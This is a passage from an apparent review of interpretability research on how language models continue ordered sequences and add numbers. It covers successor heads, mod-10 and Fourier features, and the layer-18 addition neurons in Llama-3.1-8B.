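Gould and colleagues also found individual neurons that fire with a period of 10. Teplica (2023) had independently found the same pattern earlier, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, which studied a six-layer relative of GPT-2 that had to continue runs such as "147 148 149 150". The intact model was almost always right. With all its MLP layers but only six of its attention heads working, it was still right 86% of the time.

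Teplica ablated neurons one at a time and examined the most important 0.5%. In about a third of these, the last digit explained most of the neuron's behaviour. One neuron in layer 1 responded much more strongly to numbers ending in 1 than to others. Other neurons' responses repeated every 5, 2.5 or 2 numbers, all of which divide evenly into ten. One neuron with a period of 5 belonged to a small group in layer 4 that mattered several times more than any neuron in the other layers.

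Another third of the neurons varied slowly and irregularly with the size of the number. One of these was active mostly below 30 and between 90 and 140. Teplica concluded that the model treats the last digit and the rough size as different kinds of information, and that its neurons respond much more regularly to the digit than to the size.

The last digit can also influence where a head attends, not just what it writes. One head attended from each number to the number one lower, and less strongly to those 11, 21 or 31 lower, even when Teplica shuffled the sequence. From 57, for example, it attended to 56, and less strongly to 46 and 36. This head hardly mattered for ordinary counting.

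### Changing the digit

None of this proves that the successor head uses the mod-10 features. To test that, Gould and colleagues changed the features and watched the head's output. Take the vector for "fifth", remove the feature for 5 and add the feature for 7:

$$x' = x_{\text{fifth}} - f_5 + f_7$$

If the features work as proposed, the new vector should act like "seventh", and the successor head should turn it into "eighth". The example tests whether the answer has the new digit and whether it is still an ordinal. An answer of "8" or "August" would mean that the edit had changed the type of sequence as well as the position.

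When the new digit was higher than the old one, the edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for the months. A random month would be right about one time in twelve, so 53% is a real effect, but it leaves nearly half the cases unexplained. The months are harder in some obvious ways. "May" and "March" are also ordinary words, and because November and December are the eleventh and twelfth months, the mod-10 features alone can't distinguish them from January and February.

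When the new digit was lower than the old one, the edits failed in a consistent way. For instance, shifting "35" to the digit 3 gives "43", which ends in 3 but is larger than 35.

The reason is a *greater-than bias*, the head's tendency to raise the scores of items that come after the one it reads and lower the scores of items that come before it. Ameisen and Batson saw the same bias in their 18-layer model. Swapping the last digit doesn't remove it. The rest of the vector presumably still encodes the rough size of "35", much as some of Teplica's neurons encode size rather than digits, so the head still lowers the scores of numbers below 35.

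The bias may be part of how the head counts. For "39", moving the last digit forward by one gives 0, but the mod-10 features can't distinguish between 30, 40 and 50. A head that lowers the scores of smaller numbers and gives the largest boost to those just above its input would correctly output 40. The same bias would turn the edited "35" into "43", because that is the first number above 35 that ends in 3. If this conjecture is right, the edit fails because it creates an input that never occurs naturally, with a size and a last digit that don't belong together.

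### The other digits

Gould and colleagues tried other remainders besides those of ten, and ten mattered most. They did not look past the units digit, as Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out. Levy and Geva extended the search to tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their probes place each digit *d* at a point on a circle,

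$$(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10))$$

so that 9 is next to 0. There is a separate circle for each digit of the number.

On numbers held out of the fitting, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The same method applied to base 7 was right only 8% and 5% of the time, and a probe for the whole value of the number was right less than 1% of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral reads one digit at a time, so tokenization alone doesn't explain why the models use base 10. The Llama probes also worked on number words, though less well than on numerals. At the best layer, they were right for 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

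Levy and Geva then edited the digits, as Gould and colleagues had done. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and something close to it in about half. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time.

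These figures are much worse than 89%, but they come from a very different test. Gould and colleagues edited the input of one head and examined that head's output. Levy and Geva edited one layer of a whole model and required the exact number in the final output, after 29 more layers that could use any other copy of the original number. They suspect that such copies exist, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before the edit. A digit representation can be real and causally important even if the model also holds the number in other forms.

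### Weekdays, letters and Roman numerals

Swapping one mod-10 feature for another has no useful effect on what the head outputs after a weekday or a letter, even though the unedited head increments both. The head is therefore more general than this explanation of it, since the ten features give reason to expect only that it can increment numbers.

Numbers and months may share a code that weekdays and letters lack because people often write months as numbers, in dates and on forms. They seldom number the days of the week, and when they do, some start from Sunday and others from Monday. Hardly anyone thinks of "K" as the eleventh letter. If models learn the last digit from the contexts in which numbers appear, as the experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest, they would have had few chances to learn one for "Thursday" or "K".

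The mod-10 features alone also could not handle the step from Sunday to Monday, which goes from 7 back to 1, because a step forward in last digits goes from 7 to 8. The greater-than bias makes this worse, since Monday is the earliest item in the list. The step from December to January has the same problem. Head 9.1 of GPT-2 Small nevertheless ranked Monday above the other days when given "Sunday", so at least one successor head contains something that handles the return from the last item to the first.

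*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, does treat weekdays as numbers. To work out which day comes three days after Friday, it adds in base 10 and converts the sum back into a day. The failure in Pythia may therefore be due to the model, or to the difference between adding and taking a single step, rather than to weekdays themselves.

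Roman numerals gave mixed results across the models that Gould and colleagues tried, and Llama-7B failed on them. They are awkward for any method that reads tokens without context, because "I" is usually a pronoun and "V" and "X" are also letters. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and Batson studied, one pattern that heads share makes ordinary numerals and number words raise one another's scores, but makes each Roman numeral lower the scores of all Roman numerals.

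This fits the drop from near-perfect decoding to 0.125 in the recombination experiment, where a fitted decoder could also recover a Roman numeral's position but the head could make little use of that information. The mod-10 code apparently applies well to numerals, number words and ordinals, partly to months, and to Roman numerals only in some models.

### A rule or a set of lookups

The head's entries for numbers must share parts, because a table of unrelated answers can't explain the results. If the head stored "fifth" to "sixth" and "seventh" to "eighth" as entries with nothing in common, adding a direction that also belongs to "7" and "17" would not turn the first into the second, and a probe for last digits would not work on tokens without digits.

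The shared part could be a small table, in which 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2, and so on until 9 leads back to 0, or it could be a rule that moves any digit one tenth of the way round a circle. In an attention head, both descriptions may fit the same weights. If the ten features point in independent directions, the matrix that sends each feature to the next is a cyclic shift, which can be rewritten as a set of rotations. For ten items, these rotations repeat every 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2 steps. Teplica saw neurons with four of these five periods.

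The case for a full increment rule is weaker when it comes to how far the step extends. A rule for adding one should work on any whole number, but the successor head reads one token at a time, so it can be tested only on numbers that have their own token. The greater-than bias must also supply whatever the last digit leaves out. Knowing the last digit of a sum doesn't guarantee that a model can add longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to add. Extra training on numerical targets made the last digit of the sum easy to read from the model's internal vector, but accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than before.

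The successor head is probably best described as something in between. For numbers and number-like words, it applies the same step to all items that share a last digit, and a general preference for later items helps it pick the right ten. This is close to Yetman's "fuzzy" table, which groups its inputs by shared features. It is a better mechanism than a list of memorised pairs because, once the model represents an item's last digit, the head can produce at least part of the successor without having memorised that pair.

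For weekdays and letters, the head might use some other shared code that the autoencoder and the probe were not set up to find, or its weights might store each item's successor separately. The evidence doesn't favour either account, because a high successor score is consistent with both and, as with the months, there are no further items to test.

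## Successor heads on ordinary text and in later models

A successor head that works perfectly on bare lists might still do little on books or web pages. In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues checked this for head L12H0 of Pythia-1.4B, using 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the collection of text used to train the Pythia models. At each of about 65,000 positions, they tested whether the head helped the model predict the next token.

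### What the head does in the Pile

A head's output affects the prediction directly, because the unembedding reads it from the residual stream, and indirectly, because later layers read it too. Gould and colleagues mainly measured the direct effect. They let the model run normally and changed only the final sum,

$$r' = r - h + \bar{h}$$

where *r* is the final residual stream, *h* is the head's output and $\bar{h}$ is its average output over the same batch of text. If this raises the model's loss, its penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, then the head was helping.

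They sorted the helpful cases by comparing the correct next token with the tokens that the head attended to most:

- *succession*: the next token is the successor of one of the head's five most-attended tokens, as when "15" follows "14- and";
- *acronyms*: the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended word, as when the head attends to "Defense" before "OSD";
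- *greater-than*: the next token comes later in the same sequence as one of the five, but isn't its successor, as with "first" and "third";
- *copying*: the next token is itself one of the five.

On ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss, more than any other behavior identified. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the rules.

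The rules are also fairly loose. With five tokens to choose from, a common word such as "the" could count as copying by coincidence. Some cases are hard to classify. In one, the head helped the model continue "More than two-" with "thirds", which counts as succession only if an ordinal can be the successor of a number word. Ameisen and Batson's best head mixed number words and ordinals in this way.

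Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of ablation. Indirect ablations change only what later layers receive from the head, while total ablations also change the head's direct contribution to the output.

| Ablation | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
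| Indirect, resample | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Succession is a small share of the indirect effect, which suggests that the head mostly writes the next item directly to the output instead of passing it to later layers. The percentages in each row are shares of a different total, so the steady 10% to 12% for greater-than may not represent the same amount of benefit in each row. When Gould and colleagues ablated both routes, nearly half of the head's benefit fell outside all four categories.

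They also started with text that requires a successor and tested whether the head supplies it. They collected 64 passages in which the next token was the label of the next item in a list, such as a numeral, a letter in brackets, a lower-case Roman numeral or a footnote marker. In all 64, ablating L12H0 lowered the score of the correct label more than ablating any other head did.

This is probably the best evidence that the head's operation holds across inputs. Gould and colleagues identified the head from its weights alone, and it then turned out to be the most important head for several styles of list in real documents. The test doesn't quite support their conclusion that the head is necessary for continuing numbered lists. It compares heads only with one another, not with MLP layers, and a model could still rank the correct label first after losing the head that contributes most.

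### Why one head can have several jobs

A component can implement an input-general mechanism and also do other things. The table for L12H0 has a row for every token in the vocabulary, including "Defense" as well as "Monday", so the head writes something whichever token it attends to. The ten mod-10 features take up at most ten of the head's 128 independent directions, which leaves room for other operations. Other directions could carry a word's first letter, which is needed to form an acronym.

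Gould and colleagues call such a head *interpretably polysemantic*, meaning that it has several distinct functions that people can recognise. The surrounding text doesn't always determine which function applies. Gould and colleagues give the example of a phrase beginning "the First Limited Corporation", which could reasonably lead to either "Second" or "FLC".

Many attention heads perform more than one kind of operation. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, checked every head in six models for 20 operations in four categories, which were algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation. Among heads that performed at least one operation, 38% in GPT-2 XL performed operations from more than one category, compared with 11% in the larger Llama-3.1 70B, possibly because larger models have enough heads for each to specialise more.

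In the Pile study, most of the damage from removing a successor head came from losing its other functions, so that damage does not measure how much the model relies on succession.

### Digits, number words and months in one circuit

While Gould and colleagues were studying single heads, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) were studying the components around them. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, they compared how GPT-2 Small continues numerals, number words and months. They placed short sequences in text such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They measured performance as the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown. For each kind of sequence, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal would take performance below 80% of the full model's.

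Several heads mattered in all three circuits. Head 4.4 attends from one item to its neighbours, but only when the items are in order. Head 7.11 carries information about the sequence to the final token. Head 9.1, the successor head from the earlier weekday study, attends to the last item. Removing any one of the three from a circuit reduced performance by 28% to 73%, depending on the head and the task.

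Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, which amounts to a transfer test. In these results, 100% is the performance of the full model:

| Circuit found with | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |

The circuits for numerals and number words both perform better on months than the full model does, but the months circuit keeps less than half of the full model's performance on either kind of number. Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because months need fewer components. As a control, they ran the circuit for indirect object identification, and it scored below zero on all three tasks, so the overlap is not something that any circuit would show. Alphabetical and decreasing sequences shared a few components with these tasks but differed in more.

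Lan and colleagues counted a head as correct if the next item was among its top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. By this measure, head 9.1 was correct for 87% of numerals up to 97 and 91% of number words, but it didn't appear to produce months at all. After "August", its top three tokens were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth".

Yet the small weekday circuit, which contains the same head, got nearly every month right. The two results are compatible if the head ranks "September" above the other months but ranks ordinals above all of them, and some other component favours months in general. The head passes on August's position, at least roughly, but loses most of the information about its type, month. The head can still be very useful, since removing it from the months circuit reduced the circuit's performance by 43%.

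Lan and colleagues doubted that head 9.1 does most of the incrementing. They attributed it to the MLP in layer 9, because removing that MLP reduced performance by more than 90% and the model usually didn't favour the right answer until after that layer. But these results don't establish that the MLP works out the successor. The weekday study found that this MLP lowers the score of the day already in the prompt. Even if it did nothing else, it would still look essential here, because performance is measured against the last item shown. Suppressing that item would also let the next one score highest.

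In Llama-2-7B, the counterpart of head 9.1 is head 20.17. Removing it from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. The numerals tested were only 1 to 9, because this model splits larger numbers into digits. Lan and colleagues then removed this head and two others from the full model and asked questions such as which month it will be in nine months' time. Of the 43 questions the model had previously answered correctly, it now got 37% wrong, compared with an average of 13% when three random heads were removed.

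Removing whole circuits of 80 to 90 heads destroyed nearly all two-digit addition. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because losing so many important heads could damage almost any ability.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

The successor score tests a head for one operation. Elhelo and Geva generalised the idea in a method called MAPS, which can test for any relation that consists of pairs of single tokens, such as countries and their capitals. They start from essentially the same table of weights, with one row for each input token. If $D_R$ is a list of pairs (*s*, *t*) that express a relation *R*, the head's score is

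$$\phi_R = \frac{\#\{(s,t) \in D_R : t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ tokens in row } s\}}{\#D_R}$$

For most relations *k* is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as performing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This threshold is low, but random matrices rarely reach it for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. No random matrices reached it in the other five models.

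Only one of the 20 relations concerns order, and it maps each year to the next, such as 1728 to 1729. Elhelo and Geva did not test weekdays, months or letters. They also have no result on years for Llama-3.1, whose tokenizer splits four-digit numbers.

To see whether the models used these heads, they gave them prompts containing two examples, 1300 followed by 1301 and 1000 followed by 1001, and then a new year. They removed the highest-scoring heads for the relation and compared the effect with removing the same number of other heads at random:

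| Model | Heads scoring at least 15% | Best score | Accuracy when intact | Without the top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 47 | 0.95 | 53% | 0% (54 removed) | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 14 | 0.99 | 73% | 0% (52 removed) | 77% |
| Pythia 12B | 22 | 1.00 | 92% | 0% (56 removed) | 87% |

The heads identified from the weights clearly matter for this task. Removing them barely affected unrelated tasks in the two Pythia models, but in GPT-2 XL it lowered accuracy on the one control task from 71% to 45%.

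The weights also predicted heads' outputs fairly well on short sentences such as "This is a document about 1958". Across heads in these three models, the correlation between the score from the weights and the same score measured on real outputs was 0.74 to 0.79. It rose to between 0.90 and 0.94 when Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to the year. As in the weekday prompts, some of the difference between the behaviour a head's weights predict and its actual behaviour comes from where it attends.

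The MAPS test is easier to pass than the successor score, which may explain why 14 to 47 heads per model pass it even though successor heads were found to be rare. The successor score requires a head to rank the next item above all others in its sequence, whereas MAPS only requires the next year to be in the head's top ten for 15% of years. A head that promoted a range of years close to its input, including earlier ones, could easily pass the MAPS test. Elhelo and Geva found that many heads that copy names in GPT-2 Medium also pass the test for years, which would make sense if some of these heads are copying loosely instead of counting.

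MAPS therefore confirms that several models have heads that promote the next year, but it doesn't test whether the same heads can handle other sequences. A fixed list of relations can also miss operations that nobody thought to include. Elhelo and Geva partly addressed this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe each head's most prominent mappings. This turned up a head in Pythia 6.9B that maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. These are also steps along an ordered series, but the successor score would not detect them.

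### Searching by attention instead

Xu ablated the heads with the expected attention pattern in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and the effects differed greatly between the models. This could be read as evidence that successor heads don't carry over to other models.

However, the random sets of heads that Xu ablated for comparison varied widely in their effects. In Pythia 1B, the ten sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, with a standard deviation of 29.5. The loss from ablating the selected heads was only about 0.6 standard deviations larger than the average loss from the random sets. In OLMo, the difference was about 1.3 standard deviations.

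Xu first compared the selected heads with a single random set of heads for each model. In Pythia 1B, that random set produced a drop of only 3.4 points, so the selected heads looked about eleven times as important as random ones. With ten random sets, the ratio fell to 1.8.

The accuracy totals also mostly describe counting, because the ranges that Xu gives imply that 94 of the 118 lists were numbers, 12 were months, 7 were weekdays and 5 were ordinals. If a model lost all ability to continue months, its total accuracy would fall by at most about 10 points.

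Xu's search may also have missed a successor head in at least one model, Pythia 1B. Gould and colleagues ran their Roman numeral test on every Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, including Pythia 1B, and the successor heads in all of them scored well. The five heads that Xu selected in Pythia 1B are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 of 16, whereas successor heads in other models have usually been in the middle layers or later. One of the five is a strong induction head.

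Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered performance about twice as much as ablating the equivalent group in Pythia 1B, where the drop was 28 points. Xu describes the random control for the OLMoE ablation as clean but doesn't state its result. The same heads mattered in OLMoE for two other tasks, including recalling which person lives in which city, so they are probably not specific to succession. Xu proposes that models with expert layers build many abilities on previous-token attention, but acknowledges that three tasks in one model are limited evidence for this.

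Even if that is right, OLMoE could still have a successor head. In GPT-2 Small, head 7.11 often attends to the previous token, and Lan and colleagues found it in the same circuits as successor head 9.1. A model has to recognise a list before it can continue it, and previous-token heads could help with that.

The terminology can also be misleading. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models learn to count over long inputs, calls a head "successor-like" if it attends from one character to the separator just before it. The paper explicitly does not assume that such a head increments anything.

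A direct test would be to calculate successor scores for newer models, ablate the highest-scoring heads and check whether the models still continue ordinary lists correctly. Nobody appears to have published such scores for any model released in 2025 or 2026, although the calculation needs only a model's weights. The original test set would need changes for models that tokenize numbers one digit at a time. Even "10" has no token of its own in these models, so nearly all of the 200 numerals would drop out and the score would depend mainly on words and letters.

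## One addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

A successor head moves one step along a list, but to answer "What month is six months after August?", a model has to combine a starting month with a number of steps. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours. They found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The neurons that do much of this adding also work on ordinary sums. Many researchers would have expected the model to use a different method, because its vectors for the months form a circle, which offers a simpler way to get from August to February.

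### Months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the features that point in similar directions, and examined each group. In a few groups, the vectors for weekdays or months formed a ring in calendar order. A position on such a ring takes two numbers. For month *m* they are

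$$(\cos(2\pi m/12),\ \sin(2\pi m/12))$$

On this ring, August is at 240 degrees and six months is half a turn, or 180 degrees. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of February. The step from December to January needs no special treatment. Engels and colleagues note that small transformers trained only on modular addition, where the count restarts after a fixed number, combine angles in roughly this way.

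They also tested whether larger models use the rings. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the starting day to another position on its ring, and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's. The models therefore get the starting day from the ring. But the edit comes before the model combines the day with the number of steps, so it doesn't show how the model adds them. GPT-2 has the rings too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

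Engels and colleagues also found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the ring represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little support for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the days about as far. Pushing a day halfway towards its neighbour along the ring changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

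Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is equally consistent with a model that rotates between the states in whole-day steps and one that looks up a number for each day.

Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes give a more direct reason to doubt rotation. If the model rotated around a ring, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues tested offsets of up to two full cycles. The model was always right when the starting month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. Similarly, accuracy fell from 100% to 61% for hours and from 95% to 65% for weekdays. Larger sums also tend to involve larger offsets, but even at offsets within one cycle, most errors were on questions whose answers passed the end of the list.

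### Where the model combines its inputs

To find where the model combines the month and the offset, Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a vector. The search looks for a few directions that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the columns of *R* are these directions, $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ is the vector from another prompt, the patched vector is

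$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T} h_c - R^{T} h_o)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the two prompts along the chosen directions, and the rest of $h_o$ is unchanged. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the patch has the intended effect. Suppose the original prompt is for the month two months after April, and the other is for the month six months after October. If the directions encode only the starting month, the patched model should output December, which is two months after October.

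Feucht and colleagues searched separately for the starting item, the offset and the answer in each task. They searched at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. Vectors in this model have 4,096 dimensions, but the searches used at most 8 directions for months and weekdays and at most 16 for hours and ordinary sums.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting item or the offset worked 93% to 99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the success rate for patching the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. Patching along directions for the answer now worked 85% of the time for months and at least 94% in the other tasks. This MLP therefore appears to turn the two inputs into something that determines the answer. Ordinary sums showed a similar change at the same place, although patching either number beforehand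 worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the ring and recovered it at the starting month's token in every layer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. The model seems to represent its answer on the ring only after it has finished adding.

### From 14 to February and back

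Finding the same layer in all four tasks doesn't prove that the model represents the result in the same way each time. Feucht and colleagues tested whether it does by copying results from one task into another. For example, they patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. If the model represents both results as numbers, it should answer every month question with February.

At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly, compared with about 8% for a random guess. The patched model also answered with a month instead of "14", so the later layers must have converted the number.

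They then patched in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model should then output 14, and more than 60% of these patches gave the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patch doesn't determine the hundreds digit because months never require one. None of the patches made a month more likely as the answer to a sum.

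This direction also provides the best evidence against rotation. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, and they would occupy the same point on a ring of twelve months. But when Feucht and colleagues patched them into addition prompts, the model answered 3 for one and 15 for the other, so it still has the full sum at layer 18.

The model often computes the right sum even when its final answer is wrong. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", where it should add 10 and 20 to get 30 and convert that to June. Across month questions that the model got wrong, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of its errors must therefore come from converting the sum to a month rather than from adding.

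### Adding on several circles

The model represents these sums with *Fourier features*. Each feature places a number *n* on a circle with a fixed period *T*, at the point

$$(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T))$$

so that numbers *T* apart share a position. A circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and one with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already reported that models add ordinary numbers this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the representation as a helix with only nine coordinates, which combines a straight line that tracks the size of the number with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, an openly released model with 6 billion parameters, patching in a fitted helix for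 one of the numbers raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for patching in the real vector.

Adding on these circles means solving several small problems at once. When the model works out what time it will be four hours after 18:00, it has to compute 18 + 4:

| Period of circle | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Sum of positions | Position of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
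| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7, which wraps to 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12, which wraps to 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22, which wraps to 2 | 2 |

In degrees, the last row is 324 + 72 = 396. Subtracting a full turn leaves 36 degrees, which is position 2 on a circle with 20 positions. The addition on each circle doesn't depend on a digit carried from another circle.

The circle with a period of 20 narrows the answer to 2, 22, 42, 62 and so on. The three smaller circles add no new information in principle, because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 20, but they may help with precision. The numbers 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on a circle with a period of 100, which makes them easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of a circle with a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that deal with odd and even sums, some probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Choosing 22 over 2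 or 42 still requires circles with periods longer than 20.

To show that the other tasks use these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on sums such as "8 + 5 =" and then applied them to the other tasks. Each pair of probes predicts the sine and cosine for one period. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers then used the probes' directions to change the model's internal sum in calendar and clock questions. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these edits moved probability to the intended answer in every task.

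The edits had to be very strong, enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size, and the results still varied between prompts. Most edits to "three months after January" failed, while most edits to "seven months after January" worked. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not how much they do so at their normal size.

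### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies along the directions they had found for the answer. Using a threshold chosen by eye, they selected 28 neurons for ordinary sums, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. All 16 neurons selected for months and all 15 for weekdays were among these 28, as were 25 of the 26 for hours.

The neurons fall into six groups, one for each of six periods ranging from 2 to 100. A neuron whose activation repeats every five numbers also writes to the circle with a period of 5. One neuron in the period-10 group responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00.

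Neurons in this model compute two numbers from the residual stream and multiply them. In 17 of the 28, one of these numbers depends mainly on the starting item and the other mainly on the offset, at least for questions about hours. Multiplication is useful for adding angles, since

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

On each circle, the neurons' outputs add up like vectors, and their total points at the sum. Feucht and colleagues didn't show that the neurons follow this formula exactly. A neuron that responds to certain pairs of remainders also resembles the heuristics that other researchers have found in how language models do arithmetic.

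They tested the 28 neurons with two kinds of ablation, one that set them to zero and one that set all the other neurons in the layer's MLP to zero instead. The calendar and clock rows below cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in the layer-18 MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
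| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. They are not a complete circuit, because both experiments left the attention heads and all other MLP layers intact. The model also stayed well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must be able to do some of the computation. When only these 28 neurons were left in the MLP, most errors on ordinary sums involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

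They also tried two other wordings for each of the three calendar and clock tasks. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy in all six cases, which is good evidence that the neurons' role doesn't depend on one template. Keeping only the 28 gave less consistent results. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% in the intact model to 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% with only them, so the rest of the MLP was more important for that wording.

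### Where the answers go wrong

The model correctly answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24 and 31% of those with sums from 25 to 36. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 96 and again found 100% accuracy for sums up to 12, but only 36.3% overall. That isn't comparable to the earlier study's overall accuracy of 65%, because the earlier study stopped at sums of 36.

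Todd and colleagues then tested whether arranging the model's internal representations more evenly on circles would improve its answers. They trained small sets of added weights on questions with sums up to 24. One set learned from the correct months and raised overall accuracy to 71.9%. Another set raised it to 73.3% without ever receiving the correct months. Its training only moved the representations of the starting month and the offset towards evenly spaced points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

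Training that targeted only the circles corrected the model's behaviour, which strongly supports the claim that the circles are involved in the computation. However, copying the improved circles alone into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, about as much as copying random directions. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement, so training must also have changed something important outside the circles. The conversion from sum to month is an obvious candidate, because many of the original model's errors seem to arise there. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how this conversion works.

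The difficulty with large sums may also depend on the prompt. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, including many that pass December, but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better on weekdays (92%) than on months (82%) over the same range of offsets. The two studies used different model versions, wordings and scoring, and neither isolates the cause. The high score on months weakens the argument that these models struggle to pass December and so cannot be rotating around a ring. The patching results are better evidence against rotation, but nobody has reported repeating them with the other prompt.

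The patches between weekdays and sums worked only when Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 instead of 1. Steering with the probes worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although removing the 28 neurons clearly harms its answers.

All the questions also asked about moving forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions about moving backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", or questions about how many months separate two dates. An addition mechanism might help with these, but it would need some way to subtract.

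### Number circles in other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and don't assume that other models have the same addition mechanism. The number representations the mechanism uses are much more widespread. Fu and colleagues found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector.

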